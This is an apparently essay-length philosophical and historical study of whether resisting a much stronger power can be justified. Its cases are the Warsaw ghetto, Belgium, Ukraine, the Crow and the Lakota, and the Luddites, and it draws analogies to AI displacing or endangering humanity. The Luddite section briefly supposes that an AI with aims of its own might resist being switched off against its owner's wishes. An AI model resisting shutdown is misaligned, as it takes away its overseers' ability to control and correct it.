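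In war, the corresponding rule is the success condition, which requires a "reasonable prospect" of success. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes this to mean a chance that is not very low. The rule is part of just-war theory, not international law, which allows any state under armed attack to defend itself. It is meant to stop leaders from wasting lives. McInerney, in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, adds that it makes leaders think about the harm a war will cause and gives people a way to hold them to account if the war fails.

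Philosophers disagree about how strict the rule is. Helen Frowe belongs to the revisionists, who judge wars by the same moral standards as individual conduct. She argues that neither a person nor a state may fight in self-defence if doing so will probably be futile and exposes bystanders to serious harm. For traditionalists, leaders should consider the chance of success, but a good enough cause can justify fighting even when that chance is low.

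Lang considers the objection that the rule seems to favour bullies, since resistance becomes harder to justify as the attacker gets stronger. He replies that war differs from a fight between two people because a government that fights a hopeless war sacrifices other people's lives, both those of soldiers under orders and those of civilians.

That reply is weak in the case of Warsaw, where the fighters were volunteers and the Germans intended to kill the civilians too. The political scientist Yuchun Kuo argues that a state may fight a hopeless war if the enemy will massacre its people after they surrender, because surrender would then be at least as harmful as fighting. This answers the worry about wasting the defenders' lives. But it doesn't explain what killing the attackers achieves, and some philosophers think nobody, however guilty, can be liable to harm that serves no purpose.

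The second step of the argument is also open to doubt. A few people did get out of the ghetto, and an attack on soldiers who are rounding up families may give somebody time to hide. When soldiers are taking part in mass murder, even a very small chance of saving one victim could justify shooting them. This would justify most of the resistance in Warsaw, but not an attack that had no chance of saving anyone.

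### Fighting for honour

The philosopher Daniel Statman has an answer for that case as well, which *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) quotes at length. Statman argues that an attacker threatens the victims' honour as well as their bodies, because he treats them as objects to use as he likes. By resisting, the victims show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects. Resistance therefore protects their honour even if it doesn't save their lives, so it meets the success condition. This is close to what the fighters said they were doing.

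Hereth objects with a dilemma. If people who do not resist lose their honour, then the Jews who went to the trains without fighting lost theirs, which Hereth finds morally repugnant. If those Jews kept their honour, then killing was not necessary to preserve it, and honour could not justify the killing, because defensive killing is permissible only when no less harmful means would do.

Statman could reply that an insult may deserve an answer even if staying silent is not shameful. But the answer need not be violent. Bowen argues in *Necessity and Liability* that anyone who appeals to honour must explain why hurting the attacker expresses it better than a harmless act would. The flags over Muranowski Square are a good test of whether a harmless act is enough. They hurt nobody, yet they irritated Stroop so much that he made taking them down a priority. However, they stayed up only because armed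 people were defending the building.

An appeal to honour could also justify too much force. Bowen imagines a man who can safely walk away from a would-be killer and call the police, but who stands his ground and kills the attacker. The man could say that retreating would have been dishonourable. Bowen thinks honour might justify breaking the attacker's leg but not killing him. Frowe likewise argues that it is less bad to be treated as someone who may be killed than to be killed, so defending honour justifies less force than defending life.

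Bowen also asks when the right to defend one's honour ends. If a victim can restore their honour by hurting the attacker the next day, defence is hard to distinguish from revenge. Anielewicz wrote proudly of both in his last letter.

Kuo objects that the honour argument nearly abolishes the success condition. If resisting is enough to defend one's honour, then everyone who resists succeeds, and the condition never rules anything out. Honour convincingly explains why the fighters wanted to fight, but as a justification for killing, it needs limits that Statman's version does not supply. The small chance of protecting somebody does more to justify it than honour does.

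### Belgium and partial success

A less radical answer is to keep the condition but count more outcomes as success. On 2 August 1914 Germany demanded free passage through Belgium for its army. The Belgian chief of staff, when asked, said that his army could not stop the Germans by itself and had no heavy guns. The government refused the demand anyway.

McInerney says Belgian resistance delayed the Germans by only two days. Belgium suffered about 5,000 civilian casualties that August and an estimated 30,000 over the war, and more than a million people fled abroad. Yet most writers on the ethics of war think Belgium was right, or at least entitled, to fight.

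Belgium is a harder case than Warsaw, because yielding would probably have saved many lives. The Germans wanted a route to France and did not intend to exterminate the Belgians. Lang considers the general case of an invader who will hurt nobody so long as nobody resists. He doubts that such an invader would keep its word, as the Finns doubted Stalin. But he finds it hard to say whether political independence alone is worth killing for.

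McInerney's solution is deterrence. A state that cannot stop an invasion can still damage the invader's army and show that invaders suffer losses. If this discourages later attacks, the war has defended other people, which is a just cause. His argument has the advantage of ruling out some wars, since it applies only if further aggression is likely and resistance would make that aggression less likely.

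The history of Belgium is not encouraging on this point, because Germany invaded it again in 1940. Belgium's refusal may have mattered more for its effect on Britain, which entered the war on 4 August 1914 over the violation of Belgian neutrality and would have had a weaker reason to do so if Belgium had let the Germans through. That is a large effect on other people, but it differs from the one McInerney describes.

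The uprising completely failed to deter the Germans, who went on murdering Jews for two more years. The fighters did get the attention they had hoped for. The BBC reported the uprising in early May, and the French underground press took up the story. But if being remembered counts as success, almost any doomed fight could be called successful, as long as someone survives to describe it.

*Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* (Neilsen, 2023) suggests several other partial aims, such as weakening the invader, strengthening alliances, keeping most of a country's independence or reaching a stalemate. Neilsen recognises the danger that any outcome of a war could then be called a success. One safeguard would be to make leaders state their aim before they fight, and then weigh its value and its chance of success against the expected deaths. A two-day delay, for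 example, might be very valuable, but only if an ally needs the time.

### Ukraine and the case for dropping the condition

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people in the West thought the war was already lost. According to Ukraine's ambassador in Berlin, the German finance minister told him that Ukraine had a few hours left and there was no point in sending weapons. American officials told *Newsweek* that Kyiv would fall within days. Braun (2024) collects these forecasts in *Just War and Likelihood of Success* and observes that anyone who believed them and applied the success condition strictly would have had to call Ukraine's defence unjustified.

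Kyiv did not fall, and in the third year of the war Braun described a stalemate in eastern Ukraine, with Germany as the country's main European arms supplier. The forecasters had counted Russian tanks but underestimated Ukrainian morale and the help that would come once Ukraine had shown it would fight. Their pessimism was also dangerous, because if Germany and other countries had acted on it and sent nothing, Ukraine's chances would have been much worse.

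Neilsen takes this as a reason to consider dropping the condition, at least as a test for starting a defensive war. She argues that nobody can estimate the odds reliably and that surrender may encourage other invasions without bringing safety. Braun prefers to keep the condition but give it less weight. When a country's survival is at stake, a just cause matters more than the odds, but poor odds are a strong reason to stay out of a war it could safely avoid.

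One badly wrong forecast does not make all forecasts useless. The Belgian chief of staff, for example, was right about his army. Whether forecasters were wrong about Ukraine also depends on the forecast. The prediction that Kyiv would fall within days was wrong, but by early 2023 Ukraine's government had defined victory as recovering all its territory, which experts still considered highly unlikely.

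Neilsen does not want to give up the condition entirely. She thinks it is abhorrent to send soldiers forward again and again to certain death, as commanders did at the Nek, a battle at Gallipoli in the First World War. She proposes moving the condition to the rules for how to fight. This would suit Ukraine in 2022 quite well. A country that doubts its chances can resist for a week, see what happens and decide again, although by then some people will have died and the invader may offer worse terms.

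### Risking other people's lives

Neilsen also appeals to consent. Many Ukrainians volunteered to fight, and she asks why outsiders should forbid a people to take risks for its own freedom. Broad public support makes a decision to fight more legitimate, but volunteers consent only for themselves. Ukraine also conscripted soldiers and barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving, and its children had no say. By March 2023 there had been about 18,000 civilian casualties.

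Governments can also easily overstate that support. McInerney's evidence that Belgians backed their king comes mainly from two authors writing during the war, one of whom claimed that every Belgian would make the same choice again. In a passage Braun quotes, Charles Guthrie, a British field marshal, and Michael Quinlan, a senior civil servant, warn that fighting on for national or moral values can turn into defending "the pride or obstinacy of the ruler".

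Kuo proposes that whether a state may fight should depend on who would die after a surrender. If the enemy would choose its victims at random, everyone has a reason to resist and the state may fight. If the enemy would kill only one group, Kuo thinks the state should not go to war, because people outside the group would suffer harm they could have avoided. Members of the group may still defend themselves. This rule protects the majority from dying in a hopeless war but leaves a minority to face its killers alone, and many people would say that citizens owe each other more than that.

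In Vilna the residents made their refusal clear, and the underground gave way. In Warsaw the fighters' choices affected everyone, but nobody took a vote. After the fighters set off a mine at the gate of one workshop and only 28 workers reported for transport, Stroop had the whole block set on fire. When ŻOB members later looked for shelter in the civilians' bunkers, some people panicked, fearing the Germans would follow, while others begged the fighters to stay and protect them.

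The fighters could reasonably believe that they were taking very little from people whom the Germans had already decided to kill. Most of the workers who might otherwise have gone to the camps lost about six months of life, though a few might have survived the war.

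## The Crow and the Lakota under American expansion

The Warsaw fighters could at least die in a way they regarded as honourable. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear (2006) argues that the Crow, a nation of buffalo hunters in what is now Montana, lost even that in the 1880s, because no death still open to them would have counted as brave. The Crow had sided with the United States against their old enemies the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux. The Lakota fought the Americans under Sitting Bull and other leaders, but both nations ended up on reservations.

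### Two stronger neighbours

In an 1851 treaty, the United States recognised about 38.5 million acres as Crow territory. The Lakota, who outnumbered the Crow, were already pushing west into it, and a battle in 1858 left 30 Crow dead. From 1866 to 1868 the Lakota and their allies fought and won a war against the Americans over the Powder River country, much of which the treaty had assigned to the Crow. The Americans abandoned their forts there. In 1868 they promised the Lakota a large reservation that included the Black Hills, and let them keep hunting in the Powder River country. The Crow had sided with the Americans, but their own treaty that year cut their land to about 8 million acres. By 1868, the Lakota seemed to have done better by fighting the United States than the Crow had by helping it.

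Then prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, and the Lakota refused to sell. In 1876 the government went to war to force all of them onto the reservation. The Lakota who fought wanted to keep the hills and go on hunting. The Crow wanted the Lakota out of Crow country, and had asked for American military action against them in 1873. Plenty Coups, a Crow leader then about 28 years old, later explained the alliance with the Americans as "the only one which might save our beautiful country for us". The philosopher Charles Taylor quotes him in a 2007 review of Lear's book for The New York Review of Books.

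The Crow were therefore not simply accepting defeat. They faced two stronger powers and fought one of them with the other's help.

On 25 June 1876 the American commander George Custer attacked a large Lakota and Cheyenne camp beside the Little Bighorn River, on the Crow reservation. Six Crow scouts had guided him there. The defenders killed Custer and more than 250 of his men, but the army sent more troops against them in response. Congress also stopped food supplies to the Lakota until they gave up the Black Hills. The 1868 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to agree to any sale, but only about a tenth signed, and Congress took the hills anyway in 1877. Many of the Lakota who lost the hills had stayed on the reservation throughout the war.

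Sitting Bull escaped to Canada but surrendered in 1881. In 1890 the Ghost Dance reached the Lakota reservations. Its followers believed that dancing would bring back the buffalo and remove the whites. One experienced government agent dismissed the idea that the dancers meant violence, but others feared an uprising and called in soldiers. Reservation police killed Sitting Bull on 15 December while trying to arrest him. Two weeks later, at Wounded Knee Creek, somebody fired a shot while soldiers were disarming a Lakota band that had surrendered the day before. The soldiers killed between 150 and 300 people, many of them women and children.

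### What each nation kept

Allying with the United States led to far fewer deaths for the Crow than fighting it did for the Lakota. The war of 1876–77 killed about 265 of the Lakota and their allies, and more died at Wounded Knee. The Crow lost few people in the fighting, though disease and hunger killed many people on both nations' reservations.

The Crow lost most of their land despite their alliance with the United States. According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Montana v. United States* (1981), later acts of Congress reduced the Crow reservation from 8 million acres to just under 2.3 million. The Crow lost about 94% of their 1851 territory, and about 70% of what they had when they helped to defeat the Lakota. The Lakota lost more than 7 million acres, including the Black Hills, and about 9 million more in 1889, when Congress broke up the rest of their reservation into smaller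 ones. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Lakota compensation for the hills. The Lakota have refused the money, now more than a billion dollars with interest, because they want the land back.

Politically, both nations survived. The Crow Tribe has about 12,000 enrolled citizens and its own government, and the Lakota have governments on several reservations.

Lear thinks the Crow arguably did better than they would have with any other strategy. They were too few to fight both the Americans and the Lakota, and had little prospect of beating either alone. This is a better argument for Lear's view than a comparison with the Lakota, which cannot establish it because the Lakota were more numerous and had gold under their most valued land.

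### When nothing can count as courage

Lear's book starts from something Plenty Coups told a white writer, Frank Linderman, in the late 1920s. Plenty Coups said that once the buffalo were gone, his people lost heart and never recovered, and that "after this nothing happened." Lear asks what would have to be the case for those last words to be literally true, though most people would hear them as grief.

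His answer begins with the coup, the exploit from which Plenty Coups took his name. As Taylor explains it, a Crow warrior planted a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and then had to hold that line or die. This forced the enemy to recognise a boundary, which mattered to a nomadic people whose hunting grounds moved with them. On the reservation, with the buffalo gone and war between tribes forbidden, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he would not be defending anything, so he could neither succeed nor fail at a coup.

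Lear compares two customers who want a buffalo burger. One learns that the restaurant has served the last buffalo, so she cannot have what she ordered. The other lives in a world where restaurants no longer exist, so nothing she says can count as an order. The Crow were like the second customer. Newspaper Rock (2007), a blog on Native Americans in popular culture, describes another of their losses, which was that taking an enemy's horse, once a triumph, had become theft.

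Taylor points out that a Crow warrior had much less to fall back on than a violinist whose profession disappeared. The violinist could still be a parent, a friend or a churchgoer, but a Crow father's task was to hand on a warrior's skills. Women also gained honour from their husbands' deeds in war, and both girls and boys took their names from a famous man's exploits. Lear says that people went on cooking, but only to survive, because the meals were no longer part of any larger idea of a good life.

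Pretty Shield, a Crow woman, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." The blog essay *When the buffalo went away* also quotes what she said just before this. She had beaten her granddaughter with a saddle strap for running off to a dance with a bad young man. She hoped it had helped, but she felt ashamed and no longer knew what a good grandmother should do.

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear confuses a way of life becoming impossible with its ceasing to make sense. Someone whose lover has left still understands the love and wants it back, whereas someone who has fallen out of love cannot see what the attraction was. People could still miss restaurants, so even Lear's second customer has lost only a possibility. Plenty Coups's sorrow likewise suggests that the old life still made sense to him. Lear replies in *Response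 to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he means practical intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if one thinks only about theoretical understanding. An old warrior could fully understand what a coup had been and still be unable to use the idea in deciding what to do next. That is enough for Lear's argument, although it makes the loss less total than some of his language suggests.

### Hope without a description

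When Plenty Coups was nine or ten, he went into the mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys did. *Radical Hope*, a review by the theologians Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole in The Christian Century, retells his dream. All the buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground, and spotted buffalo (cattle) came out. A storm then flattened a forest, leaving only the tree of the Chickadee, a small bird that survives by listening to others and learning from their successes and failures. The elders interpreted the dream to mean that the whites would take over the country, but the Crow might keep their lands if they learned to listen as the Chickadee does.

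People usually know what they are hoping for, as the Melians did when they hoped for Spartan ships. But Plenty Coups had no idea what a good life would be like without hunting or war. He could only commit himself to the belief that the Crow could still live well as Crow. Lear calls this hope radical because the people who have it lack the concepts to describe the good they hope for.

It also requires a different kind of courage. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and recklessness, and was thinking chiefly of battle. Lear keeps the two extremes but does not tie them to battle. In his account, the coward refuses to look at what is happening, and the reckless person makes a gesture that relieves his feelings and gets people killed. The brave person faces the loss and acts without knowing exactly what to aim for.

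The dream's practical advice was to learn. Plenty Coups sent young people to get an American education, saying of the white man, "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." In the early twentieth century he led several delegations to Washington, and their lobbying helped the Crow keep land.

Lear believes he later saw one such unforeseeable good. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he describes how Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, struggled for a year to put on an exhibition of Crow art and history in Chicago. At the celebration a tribal leader told her that she had "counted coups", which Plenty Coups could not have made sense of in the 1870s.

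### Adaptation, resignation and approval

A person who adapts keeps an aim and looks for new ways to pursue it, while a resigned person has given up the aim. Someone who approves of the stronger side's victory would not prevent it even if they could, which is how some people feel about AI replacing humanity. By his own account, Plenty Coups was adapting. He said that the Crow had not allied with the white man out of love for him, and he never fully trusted the government.

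These attitudes can be hard to tell apart from outside, because any of them may lead someone to sign the treaty and take up farming. Plenty Coups also accepted baptism. Webb (2025), in *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*, quotes Goldman's warning that radical hope can be hard to distinguish from resignation, capitulation or collaboration. The best evidence is what people do when the stronger side leaves them a choice. A leader who was resigned to American expansion, or who approved of it, would have had no reason to keep travelling to Washington to oppose it.

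Webb also worries that radical hope is close to wishful thinking. If nobody can say what the good outcome is, nobody can tell that it has failed to arrive, and almost any survival will seem to confirm the hope. The Crow version is more testable because the elders also hoped to keep the land. Measured by acreage, the Crow got a small part of what they hoped for.

### Sitting Bull and the Ghost Dance

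Lear contrasts Plenty Coups with Sitting Bull, who thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear says both men saw the ghosts of the buffalo, but Plenty Coups concluded that the herds were gone for good, while Sitting Bull concluded that they were coming back. Lear thinks the Lakota who joined the Ghost Dance mistook a wish for reality and turned to ritual instead of taking practical steps. He says both leaders deserve respect and declines to choose between them, but Taylor reads the book as showing that Plenty Coups was more realistic.

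Lear's contrast between the Crow and the Lakota is unfair to the Lakota. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog notes that Sitting Bull was suspicious of the Ghost Dance himself and merely played along. Lear also judges the Lakota by what some of them did in 1890, after they had tried war, treaties, exile and surrender. Fighting had won them a favourable treaty in 1868, and in 1876 they fought for land the treaty had promised them. Neither aim was a fantasy. Soldiers did the killing at Wounded Knee, though Lear says that the dance led to disaster.

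Some Indigenous scholars see the dance very differently. Mark Minch-de Leon's 2025 book *Indigenous Inhumanities* interprets it as a collective act of prophecy and resilience. He is an enrolled member of the Susanville Indian Rancheria in California, where an earlier Ghost Dance spread in the 1870s. If he is right, the dancers did something close to what Lear admires in Plenty Coups, who also used a vision to hold a people together after a catastrophe. But the literal promise in the dancers' vision, that the buffalo would return, was false, and Lear is right that no one could plan around it.

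### Who is telling the story

Hauerwas and Toole accuse Lear of building his insights on genocide without noticing that he does so. Lear offers the Crow as a lesson for Americans shaken by the attacks of 11 September 2001, although American culture had destroyed the Crow way of life. As Christians, the two reviewers also reject Lear's preference for Plenty Coups's pragmatism over Sitting Bull's martyrdom.

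Admiring how people bore a wrong does not excuse the wrong, and Lear consistently calls the loss a devastation. Admiration is more likely to be used as an excuse when the stronger side tells the story, because a government that has taken people's land has an interest in praising their ability to adapt.

Lear also presents cultural collapse as a possibility that everyone must live with, even in a thriving culture. For many Indigenous people it has already happened. *Sharpening our moral clarity* (Ivakhiv, 2022) quotes the Dakota scholar Kim TallBear, who writes that Indigenous and Black peoples have suffered apocalypses for 500 years. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte says in For The Wild's *KYLE WHYTE on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change* that his people's ancestors would have seen today's landscape as a dystopia. Both are discussing the environmental crisis rather than Lear, but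 their remarks make it harder to treat the Crow's history as an example of what could happen to other people.

The historical record behind the book is thin. Toole points out that Plenty Coups told his story through a translator, only a few years before he died. Plenty Coups also told Linderman, "you know that part of my life as well as I do", so "nothing happened" may have been a polite refusal to discuss the reservation years with a white man. Those years included his campaigns in Washington, which he can hardly have regarded as nothing. Lear says he does not know what Plenty Coups meant and is asking what he might have meant. His philosophical argument therefore does not depend on knowing what Plenty Coups meant, but this approach also makes the book weak evidence about how the Crow in general lived through the change.

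Crow people have responded to Lear mainly by asking about the future. When he spoke at Little Bighorn College, on the reservation, the elders asked how his own people, the Jews, had avoided extinction. They were not sure the Crow would still exist in 50 years. In *Radical Hope*, a 2007 review of Lear's book, Nader Chokr asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow. The tribal leader who said a museum curator had counted coups evidently thought they had remained Crow, and is better placed to judge than a reviewer.

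### What adaptation needs from the stronger side

Plenty Coups's strategy could work only because the Americans wanted Crow land and did not set out to kill every Crow. They broke many promises but kept enough of them that the Crow had a reservation and could defend it in Congress and the courts. In the Warsaw ghetto, where the Germans intended to kill everyone, the same strategy would have left nobody to discover a new way of life. Even against the Americans, surrender did not save the Lakota killed at Wounded Knee.

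Radical hope therefore cannot help against human extinction. It could help people who lose their work or authority to AI but survive with some means of learning and pressing their claims. How long they keep those means may depend on whether the stronger side still needs their help. The army needed Crow scouts in 1876. It no longer needed them once it had beaten the Lakota, and over the next three decades Congress took most of the Crow's remaining land.

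## The Luddites and the threshing-machine riots

In early nineteenth-century England, new machines and cheaper ways of working began to make employers less dependent on skilled textile workers and, later, farm labourers. Both groups responded by breaking machines. The textile workers acted between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, and the labourers in 1830 in the name of Captain Swing. Neither leader seems to have existed. The original Luddites had specific complaints, and their trades had tried the law first, though the word "Luddite" now suggests a blind hatred of technology.

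### What the Luddites wanted

The movement covered three regions with three different trades, which Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, treats separately.

In the East Midlands, framework knitters made stockings on frames that most of them rented. The design of the frames was Elizabethan, according to EBSCO, and the knitters objected to how employers used them. Someone with little training could make flat cloth on a wide frame, and employers had it cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. The knitters wanted an end to these "cut-ups" and a return to the old piece rates. When they stormed the house of one hosier, or stocking merchant, they smashed all his wide frames but left the standard ones alone.

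In Yorkshire, croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming it with hand shears, and a new machine, the shearing frame, threatened to destroy their trade. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers who worked at home wanted to get rid of steam-powered looms, which by 1811 could weave coarse cloth at a profit.

All three trades had tried peaceful methods. The knitters petitioned Parliament in 1778 to regulate their wages, according to Knitting Together, a website on the industry's history. They also believed that a charter from Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. The Yorkshire woollen workers asked Parliament to enforce an old ban on gig mills, another finishing machine. A parliamentary committee declined to support them in 1806, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, and Parliament repealed the old rules in 1809. The cotton weavers petitioned and went on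 strike in 1808, and later failed to get manufacturers to limit the use of power looms. Then a trade war closed foreign markets, and two bad harvests pushed up the price of food.

### Troops, trials and hangings

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Portugal and Spain in 1808. That figure comes from the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952). Randall, who also counts local militia, cites an estimate of 35,000.

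In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in the stocking and lace trades. It was already punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, but that law had been "found ineffectual", in the words of the new act (text in The Statutes Project's *The Frame Breaking Act*). One opponent in the Commons objected that the bill might take lives without preventing any crimes (Hansard). Nottingham's town clerk had already warned the government that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could get someone hanged. A Luddite verse also pointed out that a man might now as well hang for killing a hosier as for breaking a frame.

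Randall considers the act useless for prosecuting people, but thinks the fear of the gallows and the extra troops helped quieten the East Midlands. The first Nottinghamshire trials led to five convictions. The men had committed the offences before the act was passed, so the court transported them instead of hanging them.

The worst punishments came in Yorkshire. The National Archives' *Record revealed* reports that the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Three had murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Executed Today's *1813* reports that the other 14 died on a single day, most of them for attacking Rawfolds mill. The 1812 act did not cover the woollen trade, so the judges must have used other laws. In all, the government hanged or transported more than a hundred Luddites, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky writes in Project Syndicate (2014).

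### What the Luddites won

In Nottingham, frame-breaking worked at first. Knitters broke 50 frames in the village of Arnold on 11 March 1811 and more in the following weeks. On 26 March a meeting of hosiers condemned the attacks but recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have lasted through the summer. More attacks that autumn brought further concessions, including an extra sixpence a pair for some silk stockings.

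But hosiers who ignored these agreements could undercut those who kept them, and the authorities would not enforce them. The knitters therefore went back to Parliament in 1812 with a petition that collected over 10,000 signatures within days. While they were lobbying, two men shot and wounded a hosier who had reportedly cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. Randall thinks the shooting and other disorder helped the hosiers' case. The House of Lords rejected the knitters' bill in July.

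The Yorkshire croppers had a similar problem with competition. By early April 1812 most of the small workshops under threat had dismantled their shearing frames or lost them to attacks. But the large mills kept using theirs and would still take the croppers' work. A crowd of about 300 wrecked the machines at one large mill near Wakefield. At Rawfolds a few days later, the owner, William Cartwright, was waiting behind stone defences with a party of soldiers. The attackers failed to break down the doors, and two of them died of their wounds. Some croppers then tried to murder Cartwright, but their shots missed. They killed Horsfall later that month.

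In Lancashire, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms. At Middleton, gunfire from another mill killed five attackers, but its owners gave up their power looms, reportedly because their insurers would not cover the losses. No other concessions on power looms followed.

### Bargaining by riot

Economic historians have mostly dismissed machine-breaking as an irritating and futile minor obstacle, according to *Reinterpreting ‘Luddism’* (2010). Hobsbawm attacked this view in 1952. He argued that much of it was "collective bargaining by riot", a way to pressure employers before there were national trade unions, and had nothing to do with hating machines.

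Knitters were scattered across many villages and had no strike funds, so an employer could easily replace those who stopped work. But nobody could use a broken frame, and it cost the employer money. The threat of machine-breaking was useful even when nobody carried it out. In 1829 a colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that mine owners in the north-east could not cut wages without risking their mines and machinery.

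Hobsbawm gives good examples of success. Riots in the Northumberland coalfield in the 1740s won a sizeable pay rise, and weavers in the west of England got something like a collective contract after the disputes of 1726–27. But in the weavers' case the government had urged both sides to settle and had helped the weavers petition Parliament, whereas in 1812 it sent an army against the Luddites. Rioting could work when the government was willing to mediate, so the earlier cases are a poor guide to the Luddites' chances.

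Some machine-breaking also delayed the adoption of machines. Wiltshire shearmen, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, burned and smashed their employers' property in 1802. Petitioners said in 1816 that Trowbridge had had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but that the number of these machines was now increasing every day. That suggests a delay of more than ten years, although the petitioners had an interest in blaming the machines for their troubles.

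Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how much of this was the workers' doing. Many small employers disliked the new machines too, because larger rivals benefited more from them. EBSCO suggests that competition between mill owners may have played a part in the destruction of John Heathcote's lace mill in 1816.

### The Swing riots

Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers of 1830 had delayed machines more effectively than anyone else. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer people. The riots began in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Rioters demanded higher wages and the removal of the machines, and by the end of the year they had attacked 514 threshing machines.

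The courts tried more than 2,000 people. They sentenced 252 to death, 19 of whom were hanged, and transported at least 481 to Australia, according to *Captain Swing* (The History Jar, 2026) and *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020).

Caprettini and Voth examined whether threshing machines had caused the unrest, since a poor harvest, low incomes and news of revolution abroad may also have contributed. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines listed in agricultural surveys, and matched the results to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

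That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on England's heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines. Before 1830, these parishes had been no more or less prone to unrest than others. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, the difference in rioting between parishes with heavy and light soil shows the machines' effect.

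By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in a simple regression. The larger number overstates the effect of a single machine, because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had one advertised. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, still more than twice the parish average of 0.3. The method would exaggerate the effect if wheat-growing areas had other reasons to riot in 1830, but the evidence that machines led to more riots is convincing.

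The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive because they come from simple regressions.

Whether the riots delayed mechanisation is less certain. Hobsbawm says the wage rises were soon lost but threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. The abstract of an earlier discussion paper by Caprettini and Voth, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The published article leaves this claim out. The riot areas also had more machines to begin with, which could explain some of the slowdown.

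Many farmers were happy to see the machines go. In one part of Wiltshire, a magistrates' clerk reported that farmers were putting their machines out in the open for the rioters to destroy. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, reprimanded magistrates who had advised farmers to stop using them. The labourers probably did delay the machines, but they had help from employers who did not much want them.

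### Stopping, delaying and changing the terms

People who resist a technology may want to stop it for good, to delay it, or to change its terms, meaning who uses it, for what, and who gets the profits. None of these groups stopped anything for good, but some of them got part of what they wanted:

| Group | Delay | Better terms |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands knitters, 1811–12 | Little sign of any | Higher piece rates for some months |
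| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | In small workshops but not in most large mills | None |
| Lancashire and Cheshire weavers, 1812 | At a few mills | None |
| Wiltshire shearmen, 1802 | Probably more than ten years | Unclear |
| Farm labourers, 1830 | Probably some years | Higher wages, soon lost |

A delay can greatly help the people who get it. A shearman of 50 who kept his trade for another ten years might never have needed a new one, even though the machines eventually came.

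The break-even formula misses this because it has only one kind of victory. Suppose that workers value stopping a machine at 100, delaying it by ten years at 40, yielding at 10 and defeat at 0. Fighting has a 1% chance of stopping the machine and a 30% chance of delaying it, so it is worth

0.01 × 100 + 0.30 × 40 = 13

Fighting is then worth more than yielding. Someone who counted only a permanent ban as success would value fighting at 1 and give in. But if defeat is worth −5, because the losers may hang, the value of fighting falls to about 9.6 and yielding is slightly better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fighting can make sense even with almost no chance of stopping a machine, and how harsh punishment can change that.

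Changing the terms on which machines are used may also bring longer-lasting gains than smashing them. Hobsbawm says that British unions tried to "capture" new machines for workers on union pay and conditions from the 1840s, and more widely from the 1890s. Unions could keep up the pressure year after year, whereas the knitters lost their gains as soon as employers stopped honouring them.

Timing matters for all of these aims. Hobsbawm observes that employers usually brought in machines during good times, when jobs were plentiful and few people objected. By the time a slump came, new workers were already running the machines, and the former workers could only attack from outside. Butler's letter raised the same problem.

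### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Luddites lost to the people who owned the machines, although Skidelsky writes that "the machines won." A shearing frame had no aims and could not defend itself, and an owner who became frightened enough or lost enough money would stop using it for good. Opponents of AI can still put pressure on owners and governments in this way, and the campaign against superintelligence does so peacefully. But an AI with aims of its own might resist being switched off, even if its owner wanted it off.

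The Luddites' descendants found other work. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that technology destroyed particular jobs, but total employment kept growing in the long run. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of 127 studies of industrialised economies since the 1980s, likewise finds little evidence of lasting mass unemployment, although job losses can be significant. Long-run growth did little to help a cropper who lost his work in 1812. The pattern may not hold for AI, because a shearing frame could do only one job, while superintelligence could do nearly all mental work. If it doesn't hold, displaced workers would have no equivalent of the manufacturing towns where some farm labourers found work.

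The value of delay and better terms depends on what people stand to lose. A share of the proceeds might satisfy someone who loses a job to AI, but people facing extinction would need safety requirements that developers must meet before they build the system. A delay would give everyone more years of life and researchers more time to make AI safe. But the Yorkshire croppers' experience suggests that a delay would have to bind the largest developers, because the danger would remain if only the small ones stopped.

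## Experiments on when people resist and when they accept

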